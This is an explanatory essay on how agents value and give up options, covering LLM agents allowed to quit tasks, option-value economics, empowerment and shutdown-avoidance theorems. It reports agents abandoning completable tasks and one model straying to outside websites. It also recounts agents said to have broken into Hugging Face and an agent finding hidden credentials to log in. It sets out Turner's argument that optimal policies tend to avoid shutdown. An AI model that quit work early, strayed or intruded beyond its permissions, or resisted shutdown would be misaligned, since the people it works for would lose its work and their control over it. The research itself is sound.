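Agents often continue long after they stop making progress. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to quit and measured the benefits and drawbacks. They tested four openly available models in five text-based environments, including household chores, science experiments and adventure games. Without this option, an agent worked until it succeeded or reached its limit of 40 steps.

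In one design, an added prompt instruction let the agent write "EXIT" as part of an action. In another, the same model read the history in a separate call after every step and answered yes or no to whether the agent should stop. In a combined version, the separate check proposed an exit and the agent decided whether to confirm it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks, with the average number of steps in brackets.

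| Model | No exit | Exit instruction | Separate check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 (33.4) | 14.2 (15.9) | 20.9 (9.6) | 21.6 (16.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 (19.0) | 61.2 (13.8) | 70.2 (13.4) | 80.6 (17.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9 (34.8) | 14.9 (23.9) | 11.2 (24.9) | 17.2 (32.7) |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2 (25.9) | 31.3 (17.4) | 57.5 (20.5) | 57.5 (25.7) |

The loss of performance was small for some combinations and large for others, though Lu and colleagues describe it as minor. The separate check shortened the smaller Llama model's average run by more than two thirds and lowered its success rate by only about 2 percentage points. But the exit instruction reduced Mistral 24B's successes by almost half. In BabyAI, a grid world where agents find and move objects, the separate check stopped the smaller Llama model after an average of 6.6 steps and reduced its success rate from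 41.1% to 16.1%.

The researchers measured waste by counting the steps an agent took after its last useful one. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and then wanders for five steps before failing has wasted five steps, and it could have quit after the third subgoal without losing anything. But if it would have reached the fourth subgoal on the fifth step, quitting early would have made it fail the task, and the agent has to decide without knowing which would happen.

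The wording of the exit instruction may also matter, but the experiment can't show how much, because the two versions differed in what they allowed as well as in tone. The stricter version told agents to leave once the task appeared complete "or no further progress is likely". The milder one mentioned only a finished task that needed no more attempts, so only the stricter version clearly permitted giving up.

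Each model received only one of these instructions in the reported results. The two larger models got the strict version, and their success rates in ALFWorld fell by 15 and 27 percentage points. The two smaller models got the milder version, and theirs fell by 9 and 6 points. The strict wording may have caused the larger drops, but the larger models also had more successes to lose. As a share of the original success rates, the losses were about 20% and 46% with the strict wording and 39% and 29% with the milder one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the larger Mistral model may be more sensitive to exit instructions, but its stricter wording could also explain the result. In early trials, they noticed that strict wording of the separate check easily made the larger Llama model stop, so they gave that model a milder version of the check.

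These experiments show that permission to leave can be enough to make an agent abandon tasks it would have completed. They are not a full test of termination bias, because the researchers did not train the models or penalize steps, so we can't tell from them whether training with step penalties would make this more common.

Stopping early does less harm when another model can take over. In a further test, Mistral 24B worked on the household tasks until the separate check stopped it, and Llama 3.1 70B then used the rest of the 40 steps. This raised the success rate by more than 10% compared with letting Mistral continue. Llama finished about 15 of the abandoned tasks, including seven that Mistral had failed alone. Stopping early lost only two tasks that Mistral had completed without an exit. Part of the gain came from using a better model, since Llama completed 76.1% of the tasks by itself.

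Agents may also end their own runs to help other agents. According to a Social Europe commentary, *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ended their own runs to produce information the others could use.

### Runs with no task to finish

The 18 histories in Szeider's study came from agents that had no assigned task. He ran three agents on each of six models from 2025 and told them they could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the agent's final response became a private note to itself, and the controlling program immediately called the model again. The agents could keep memories from one cycle to the next and send messages to a human operator.

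In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent worked on a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In all three runs with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophical questions about its own nature. No agent in the 18 runs tried to persist beyond its session, asked for more capabilities or complained about existing in separate cycles.

The agents could not run code, copy files or reach other computers, so they could hardly have done more to persist than ask the operator or leave notes in memory. They may also have had little reason to expect an end. Their prompt described continuous exploration, with another cycle after each response, and its published text doesn't include the ten-cycle limit.

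One agent did discuss an ending with its operator. It asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, and the operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent wrote that wasted cycles could not be recovered and that knowing the game was finite might give it more meaning, but did not ask for more time.

The sample is also small. If 15% of such runs included an attempt to persist, 18 independent runs would still include none about 5% of the time. The agents had no assigned task, so they lacked the reason to keep running that a goal provides. Separate experiments on resistance to shutdown test agents that have a goal. The agents in this study also could not choose to stop, because every response they completed started another cycle.

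## What an open option is worth, and when giving it up pays

An agent that uses up a tool or ends its own run loses whatever it could have done later. In the 1970s economists worked out how to value such a loss, for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The value depends on what the decision-maker expects to learn. A larger set of options is usually worth at least as much as a smaller one, but sometimes a person gains by removing an option in advance.

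### Quasi-option value

Suppose a repairer has a tool that works only once. Using it on today's job pays 5, and the job will still pay 5 if it waits until tomorrow. Another job will turn out to be worth 12 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise.

If the repairer has to choose between the jobs without finding out what the other one is worth, the other job's expected payoff is 0.4 × 12, or 4.8. That is less than 5, so keeping the tool is worth 5. If she will find out before she has to choose, she can take the other job when it is worth 12 and the job worth 5 when it isn't. Keeping the tool is then worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5, or 7.8. The difference of 2.8 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open because information will arrive before the choice must be made.

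Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for land that a developer cannot restore. Henry (1974) developed a closely related idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Analysts often replaced uncertain future payoffs with their averages. In the example, this makes using the tool today look exactly as good as keeping it.

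If a and b are the uncertain payoffs of two later choices, the quasi-option value is

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]),

where E is the expected value and max picks the larger number. It can't be negative, because someone who learns the payoffs can always ignore them and choose as she would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that it doesn't depend on disliking risk either, since the calculation uses plain averages of money. An older concept called "option value" did come from risk aversion and could be negative, which is why Arrow and Fisher added the "quasi".

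OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three things that give an open option its value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The learning must also be able to change the choice. If the other job would turn out to be worth either 12 or 6, the repairer would take it in both cases, so finding out which would add nothing.

Partial information also has some value. Suppose the repairer can only run a test that is right 80% of the time. After a good result, the other job is worth about 8.7 on average, so she takes it. After a bad result, it is worth about 1.7, so she does today's job. Keeping the tool is then worth 6.64, and the quasi-option value falls from 2.8 to 1.64.

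In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) describe the value as a correction to a faulty calculation. An analyst who uses averages can reach the right decision by adding a notional tax of 2.8 to the irreversible action. If the analyst's calculation already allows for future learning, adding the tax would count the value of that learning twice.

### Waiting to invest

In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck asked a similar question about a firm that can build a factory now or later. Fisher sets out a simple version of their model in which the factory costs 1,000 and the interest rate is 10%. The factory earns 120 this year and, from next year, either 180 or 60 a year forever, with equal probability.

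Building now has an expected profit of 320, so under the usual rule the firm should build. But if earnings fall to 60, it will lose 280. A firm that waits a year builds only if earnings rise, and then makes 980. Half of 980, discounted by one year, is about 445, so waiting is better by about 125, even though the firm gives up this year's earnings.

If the factory costs only 500, waiting is worse than building now. The factory is worth building even if earnings fall, so the firm would make the same decision whatever it learned. Building now earns 820, and waiting earns about 745.

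According to Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), later work showed that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value differ, though Fisher had argued that they are formally equivalent. The quasi-option value measures how much learning adds if the decision-maker waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off she is for being able to wait. To see the difference, suppose the repairer's customer offers a bonus for finishing today's job today, so it pays more now but still only 5 tomorrow.

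| Using the tool today pays | Keeping it is worth | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Keep it |
| 7 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | Keep it |
| 8 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 0 | Use it |

Fisher's proof subtracts two expressions and cancels their common terms, but the cancellation works only if waiting would be at least as good as acting even without new information. This condition holds only in the first row of the table.

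The table also shows that a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. With a payment of 7, using the tool today is worth 2.2 more than saving it for the other job (7 − 4.8). Traeger's rule compares this advantage with the quasi-option value of 2.8 plus 0.2, the repairer's gain from being able to do today's job tomorrow even if she learns nothing. The total of 3.0 exceeds 2.2, so she should wait. With a payment of 8, the advantage of acting now is 3.2, and she should use the tool.

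### Preference for flexibility

These calculations need a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started instead from how a person ranks sets of options when she will later choose one option from the set she picks. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains, and he allowed two sets combined to be strictly better than either alone.

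Someone who knows what she wants would never rank sets in that way. If she is choosing a restaurant and knows she prefers fish to steak, one that serves both is worth the same to her as one that serves only fish. But suppose she is equally likely to want either when she arrives, and the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant with only one of the dishes is then worth 7 to her on average, and one with both is worth 10.

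Kreps proved that, under one more condition on the rankings, a person who values flexibility behaves as if she were uncertain about her own future tastes. She may not be able to describe those tastes, and economists later used the model for people who expect surprises but can't say what they will be. So an agent could have a reason to keep a tool even if it can't name a use for it.

A weakness of the model is that different lists of future tastes can explain the same rankings. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) removes most of this ambiguity by considering a richer collection of options. It also drops the assumption that more options are never worse, so the person can want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others.

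### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

Intuitively, someone who expects to learn more should keep more options open, and Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this holds when the choice is all or nothing. Information can only raise the value of waiting, and it has no effect on the value of an action that fixes everything that follows. Therefore, if waiting is best with poor information, it is still best with good information.

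The result can fail when the decision is how much to commit. In Epstein's theorem, the value of committing one more unit is a function of the person's later beliefs. Better information spreads those beliefs further apart. If the function curves upwards, the spread raises its average and the person commits more, while if it curves downwards, she commits less. If it does neither consistently, whether she commits more or less depends on the kind of information.

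In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. Leaving another hectare unpaved helps only if the planner later wants to keep it as farmland. If not, the planner can pave it at that point. Better information therefore leads the planner to pave less at first, as intuition suggests.

A person who expects to learn more may save less, even though saving money keeps options open and spending it is irreversible. Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three periods. Savings from the first period keep their value, while savings from the second either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. The table shows how much she saves in the first period, depending on whether she will learn the return on second-period savings before the second period. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra spending loses value to her as she spends more.

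| Relative risk aversion | Saves if she won't learn the return | Saves if she will |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | No difference | No difference |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Epstein explains the pattern with two opposing effects. Information makes savings more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also improves the saver's prospects, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now. The second effect is stronger when relative risk aversion is above 1.

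A firm can respond to better information by making a larger irreversible purchase. In another of Epstein's models, a firm orders machines first, hires workers later and learns the price of its product last. Suppose its output is proportional to K^(1/4) × L^(1/2), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, and the price is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If the firm knows it will learn the price before hiring, it orders about 56% more machines, because it can then hire many workers when the price is high, and those workers will need machines. If workers could easily replace machines, better information would reduce the order.

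Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some conclusions about quasi-option value change when a developer can choose any amount of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the preference for flexibility still holds more widely than economists had recognised. This preference fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings model means relative risk aversion above 1.

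All of this assumes that information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, but sometimes only the irreversible action produces it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. They accept that this strengthens the case for some development. But they argue that much of the uncertainty about developing land concerns the environment, and research can reduce it without any building. They add that if a few exploratory wells reveal most of what there is to know, the argument supports drilling those wells, not developing the whole field. A learning agent that can find out about a ledge only by stepping off it can't run a smaller test first.

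### The cost of never committing

An option produces nothing until somebody uses it. Suppose the repairer values each payoff 10% less for every day she waits. If news about the other job arrives tomorrow, keeping the tool is worth 0.9 × 7.8, or 7.02. That is more than the 5 she would get by using it today, so she should wait. If the news is five days away, keeping the tool is worth only about 4.6, and she should use it today.

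The repairer may not know when the news will come. If it arrives each day with a fixed probability, waiting is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 20%. If she is always sure that it will come tomorrow, she will compare 7.02 for keeping the tool with 5 for giving it up, and keep it every day. If the news never comes, she earns nothing. Each decision was correct given what she believed, so the remedy is to update that belief after each day without news.

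### Ruin as extra discounting

An agent can also lose its options by accident, as the delivery robot could on every trip through the crowd. For an agent that counts only the rewards it collects while it is running, this risk works like extra discounting. Without the risk, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 when γ is 0.99. If the agent has a 99% chance of surviving each step, its effective discount factor falls to 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, and the same rewards are worth about 50. The agent could therefore give up almost half of every reward to remove the risk and be no worse off.

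The comparison with discounting is limited because an agent's actions can change the risk but not its impatience. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets (1992)* describes the opposite effect. When a society is uncertain about its future preferences, the value of keeping a natural asset can, under certain conditions, act like a lower discount rate on future benefits.

### Staking everything

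Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any share of her money on a coin flip that she wins with probability 0.6. A win doubles her stake and a loss forfeits it. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 20% per bet, so after ten bets it is about 6.2 times what she started with. But she has any money left only if she wins all ten, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

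In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet. If the gambler stakes a share f, this is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The best value of f is 0.2, so she should stake 20% of what she has each time. The table shows the result of 100 bets for someone who starts with 1. The median is the result with 60 wins and 40 losses.

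| Share staked each time | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 20%. A gambler who stakes 40% will more often than not end up poorer than she started, even though every bet is in her favour. The coin-toss agent that gained 50% on heads and lost 40% on tails faced the same problem. The Kelly bettor never stakes everything, so she always has money left for the next bet.

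Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Someone who values each extra unit of money as much as the last makes no mistake by maximising expected wealth instead. A Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than she will. But on the rare occasions when she wins, she wins enough to make up for all her losses, and her average wealth after ten bets is 6.2, against 1.5 for the Kelly bettor.

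Her position is even less strange if she has many separate chances. If 1,000 gamblers each stake everything ten times on their own coins, an average of about six survive, with 1,024 each. The chance that they all lose everything is about 0.2%. An owner who pools their winnings could reasonably tell them to bet that way. If each made 100 such bets, no realistic number of gamblers would make even one survivor likely.

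The reply is weaker when large gains stop being useful. Suppose the gambler gets no value from anything above 100 times her starting amount. Ten all-or-nothing bets are then worth, on average, only 0.6 times that starting amount, so she would do better not to play. Many agents in reinforcement learning theory have rewards with an upper limit, so they could not count on an enormous win to compensate for ruin.

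A strict follower of Kelly's rule would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything, whatever the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet most people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits whenever they cross a road. The choice between the two rules depends on how much extra wealth is worth, and we can't work that out from the mathematics of betting.

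### Binding one's later self

An extra option does not harm the repairer or the gambler, because they can leave it unused. But an option can do harm if the person who chooses later will want something different from the person planning now.

Suppose someone can collect 10 on Friday or 15 on Saturday, and she gives half weight to any payment she can't have that same day. On Thursday the payments are worth 5 and 7.5 to her, so she plans to wait for Saturday. On Friday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the 10. So on Thursday she would pay up to 2.5 to make the Friday payment unavailable.

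The economist Robert Strotz analysed this kind of conflict in 1955 and described two ways of dealing with it. A person can commit in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If she can't commit, she can choose the best plan that she will actually follow. Suppose that on Thursday she can swap the whole offer for a guaranteed 12 on Saturday. The 12 is worth 6 to her on Thursday, which is less than the 7.5 she hopes for but more than the 5 she will actually get, so she should swap.

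On Friday, however, the lock makes her worse off by her own judgement. Anyone who calls the commitment rational has to give priority to what she wanted on Thursday. That is easy to justify for Ulysses, because the Sirens would have killed him, but harder when both sets of preferences are sensible.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give another reason to remove an option, which applies even to someone who will resist it. They value a set of options A as

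U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is how good the person judges option x to be on reflection, and v(x) is how tempting she finds it. She chooses the option with the highest u(x) + v(x). Her cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she chooses.

Suppose a writer can spend the evening working, with u = 10 and v = 0, or watching television, with u = 4 and v = 3. She works, because u + v is 10 for working and 7 for television, but having to resist the television lowers the value of her evening to 7. With no television in the house, the evening would be worth 10. If the television's v were 8 instead, she would give in and the evening would be worth 4. In Strotz's analysis, an option she never takes would not lower the evening's value.

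Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, say that in problems with finitely many steps, their model covers all the behaviour that changing preferences can produce, and some that changing preferences can't. The model involves no conflict between an earlier and a later self, because the person's ranking of whole sets of options stays the same. So buying a lock to limit one's own later choices doesn't prove that one's preferences will change.

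The model also assumes that combining two sets of options never gives a result worse than both. In a paper accepted in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that this assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For instance, a writer with a television and a games console might find it more tiring to resist both than to resist either alone. People do sometimes accept restrictions on themselves. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2017) lists among the main empirical work a study of a savings product in the Philippines that customers could use as a commitment.

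A lock also gives up quasi-option value, since circumstances may change. Suppose that on some evenings the writer is ill, when television is worth 12 to her and work 2. Getting rid of the television leaves her 10 worse off on those evenings and 3 better off on ordinary ones. She should get rid of it only if she expects to be ill on fewer than about 23% of evenings. A timer that locked the television only on ordinary evenings would be better, if she could build one she couldn't fool.

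### Binding oneself against a rival

Removing an option can also benefit an agent by changing what someone else does. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, made this idea central to the study of conflict. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy that knows this may decide not to attack.

In one small game, an incumbent firm has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it by cutting prices.

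| What happens | Incumbent earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 3 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | 0 | −1 |

Once the rival has entered, the incumbent does better to accommodate, which earns it 1, than to start a price war, which earns it 0. The rival can work this out, so it enters, and the incumbent earns 1. Now suppose the incumbent first makes accommodation impossible, perhaps by signing a contract that forces it to match any lower price. The rival expects a price war and stays out, so the incumbent earns 3, which is 2 more than it would have earned by keeping the option to accommodate.

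The incumbent gains only if the rival knows about the contract. A rival that doesn't know will enter, and the incumbent will then have to fight and earn 0, which is less than it would have earned by keeping its options open. A rival may also enter because it is too stubborn to be deterred. The commitment is worth making only if the chance of entry, for either reason, is below two thirds.

The rival also has to believe that the commitment is real. If it thinks there is a probability q that the incumbent can't accommodate, entering is worth −q + (1 − q), or 1 − 2q. It will stay out only if q is above one half. A promise to fight would not persuade it, because the incumbent would want to break that promise as soon as the rival entered. Nor would a contract that the incumbent could cancel cheaply. Irreversibility, which was a disadvantage in the repairer's problem, makes the threat credible here.

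Finally, the incumbent has to act first. If the rival has already built a factory that it can't sell, giving up the option to accommodate only lowers the incumbent's earnings from 1 to 0. If both sides can commit at the same time, each may bind itself hoping the other will give way, and both then end up in the price war.

The same conditions apply when the other party is a partner rather than a rival. The robot that sets a timer to disable its motors at six o'clock gets a day's work only if its owners can inspect the timer, are convinced that the robot can't reset it, and see it running before they decide whether to let the robot onto the platform. If they would have let it on anyway, the robot gains nothing by giving up its ability to move after six.

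## Measuring an agent's remaining options

The repairer could value her one-use tool because she knew which jobs might turn up and what they would pay. Most agents lack this information, so researchers have looked for a single number that measures how much an agent can still do. A designer can then have the agent maximise this number or penalise the agent for lowering it. Some of these measures count the outcomes the agent can choose between, some count its actions, and others count the goals it could achieve. The same change can lower one measure and leave another unchanged.

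### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions going in and its later state coming out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits that the actions can carry into the future state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here, s is the current state, A is the action, and S′ is the later state. The mutual information I measures how much knowing the later state reduces uncertainty about the action, and p(a) is a probability distribution over actions.

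When each action has only one possible result, an agent that can bring about N different states has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. The table shows this for one step by a robot that can move in four directions or stay put.

| Position | Different states it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| In a trap with no exit | 1 | 0 bits |

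The robot has five actions in every row. In the corner, two of them push against a wall and have the same result as staying put, so they add no options.

Random outcomes don't increase empowerment either. Suppose a robot has a left button and a right button, and each works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it the opposite way. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked. If they work only half the time, its empowerment is 0, even though it ends up on the left and on the right equally often.

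The random choice of actions serves only to measure the channel. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, points out that an agent driven by empowerment instead typically moves to the nearby state with the highest empowerment. A wrecked robot has zero empowerment, so such an agent will not step off a ledge if it can go anywhere better, even without a reward for surviving.

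However, the robot may not keep its distance from the ledge. Looking one step ahead from beside the ledge, it has five different outcomes, including being wrecked, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as on open floor. Looking two steps ahead, it can reach 13 cells from open floor (3.70 bits), but beside a long ledge its only outcomes are nine cells and the wreck (3.32 bits). With a longer horizon, empowerment therefore begins to drop at a greater distance from the ledge.

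The result also depends on which outcomes the designer counts. The robot arm that pushed its object off the table could still move, so it had empowerment over its own position but none over the object.

### Estimating empowerment in larger environments

With five actions, there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and almost ten million sequences of ten. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with some probability for each sequence and adjusts these probabilities until the information stops rising. It has to do this separately for every state. Ordinary values are easier to compute because the value of one state follows from the values of its neighbours, but empowerment can't be computed this way.

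Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, used a horizon of five steps even on a 5-by-5 grid, because ten steps would have required too much computation. The grid had food in two opposite corners, eight steps apart. The empowerment agent went to one food source and stayed near it, since the other was beyond its horizon.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment without listing sequences. The agent learns many skills, each of which is a policy with its own code, and a classifier predicts the code from where the agent ended up. If the classifier predicts well, the agent can choose between many distinguishable futures, and the classifier's success gives an approximate lower bound on empowerment. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which the skills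 lead to different places.

They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier method that explored without outside rewards unlocked about 5.5. In example runs, the agent also dodged and killed zombies, although its reward had no term for survival. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

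This success depended on counting only changes to the agent's inventory. Ji and colleagues left out the agent's health because an agent empowered over its own health would value skills that damage it. The choice of what to count also changed the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. The robot walked to the middle of the arena when they counted everything, including its joints, but to the ball when they counted only the ball's position.

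### Empowerment in language-model agents

Text adds another difficulty, because many different sentences can describe the same state. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then estimate how much an agent's action reveals about a later state.

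Effective empowerment measures how much control an agent exercises through the actions it actually takes, rather than through the best possible way of choosing them. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state therefore has zero effective empowerment there, however many other actions are open to it. Its effective empowerment can be much less than the control it has kept in reserve.

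Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. Models with higher effective empowerment earned more reward on three of the four sites, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

A high score could also come from activity that had nothing to do with the task. One model left the copy of Reddit in 40% of its runs and browsed outside websites, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages. The estimate counted these messages as influence, so weaker models scored higher than stronger ones.

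The measure may be more useful for spotting when an agent suddenly gains influence. The researchers removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but their approximation can.) The agent got no reward for logging in, and nothing in the method marked logging in as important. An agent that deleted its own credentials should show less influence afterwards, though this test covered only gains.

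### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents should seek variety. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent gets no outside reward and instead maximises

V(s) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ [αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)].

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. A choice between k equally likely actions has an entropy of ln k. The first term, weighted by α, rewards unpredictable actions, and the second, weighted by β, rewards unpredictable results.

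In an absorbing state that leaves only one action with one result, both entropies stay at zero. Entropy is never negative, so no other state can be worth less. The agent therefore avoids death without any reward for survival, as in Martin and colleagues' Theorem 7.

It does not avoid death completely, though. Suppose a robot cares only about action entropy (α = 1, β = 0) and has five actions, four that keep it on its platform and one that takes it over the ledge. Under the best policy, the probability of each action is proportional to e^(γ × the value of the state it leads to). The value of being on the platform then satisfies

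V = ln(4e^(γV) + 1),

and the robot steps off with probability 1/e^V. If γ = 0.5, V is about 2.89 and the robot has a 5.6% chance of stepping off at each step. If γ = 0.9, V is about 13.9 and the chance is about one in a million. The fatal action always adds a little variety, but a patient robot has too much to lose to take it often.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in several simulations. In one, an agent lived in four rooms with food in each and died if its energy ran out. It visited all four rooms when it had plenty of energy and went almost directly to food when it was low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a mouse learned to lead a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it. The mouse went clockwise about half the time, while an agent rewarded for staying alive did so up to 90% of the time.

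The researchers had added random actions to these reward-driven agents so that they lived about as long as the occupancy agents. The comparisons therefore show that occupancy agents vary their behaviour more over a lifetime of the same length, not that they live longer. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found a similar pattern when the agent couldn't see from a distance whether food was available. They compared the occupancy agent with an active inference agent, which seeks preferred states and informative observations. At a setting where both lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the two food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Active inference agents with less random policies lived longer but stayed near one source.

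Variety and control can conflict. In one version of the four-room world, one room moved the agent at random whatever it did. One-step empowerment is zero there because the agent's actions don't affect the next step. But an occupancy agent with β above zero values unpredictable results and could be drawn to the room. More patient agents spent less time there because they could not reliably reach food from it.

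The survival drive also depends on how the designer describes death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave an agent with no energy only one available action and set the value of that state to zero. But the robot stuck on its back in a pit can still send five different commands to its wheels, though none has any useful effect. Its action entropy is still ln 5 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the pit has a value of about 16.1, compared with 13.9 for the platform with the deadly ledge. Raising β doesn't help, because nothing unpredictable happens in the pit. The principle protects an agent from incapacitation only if the designer recognises that the agent's commands have stopped working and removes them from the list of actions.

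### POWER and the tendency to avoid shutdown

Neither of these measures considers what the agent might want to do with its options. Alexander Turner and colleagues took goals into account in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined the POWER of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

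V*(s) is the value of the best policy for a given reward function, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent's later choices can't affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it must stay forever in the room it picks. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. A very patient robot will choose shutdown only when shutdown has the highest reward of the four final states, which happens for one goal in four.

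Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on this way of drawing rewards. If a goal gives 1 point for shutdown and nothing for the rooms, moving that point to each of the other final states produces three more goals, and the robot avoids shutdown under all three. More generally, if the final outcomes available after one action match some of those available after another, the action with more outcomes is at least as good under at least half of the goals made by rearranging any starting goal's rewards among the states. Since shutdown usually leads to one outcome and carrying on leads to several, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

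The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and already understands. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally and that its rewards depend on which state it is in. The result about shutdown also requires a patient agent. If γ is close to zero, the robot mainly compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the corridor, and each is higher for half of the goals. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement with a theorem that covers any decision-making process that can be made to pursue many different outcomes by changing its parameters.

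A theorem about most possible goals does not show which goals a trained agent will have. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they can pick one of the minority that favour shutdown.

The tendency also depends on how the model describes the future. Suppose the robot can decide, just before shutting down, which of three people will receive its crates. If its goals can depend on who gets them, there are three final outcomes with shutdown and three without, and a patient robot prefers some form of shutdown under half of the goals. With 1,000 outcomes after shutdown and 1,001 without it, the robot prefers to carry on under 50.02% of goals, which is too small a majority to be much use for prediction.

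In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a mixed verdict on the wider claim that agents with very different goals will adopt the same means, including staying alive and acquiring resources. Like Turner and colleagues, he considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rational agents do lean towards leaving themselves more choices later, leaving less to chance and keeping their present desires.

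But Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Staying alive doesn't always leave an agent with more choices than the alternatives would, so a preference for having choices later is not the same as a preference for survival. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. His result doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' theorem, but it limits what one can infer from the theorem about an agent whose goals and environment are unknown.

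### Penalties for losing options

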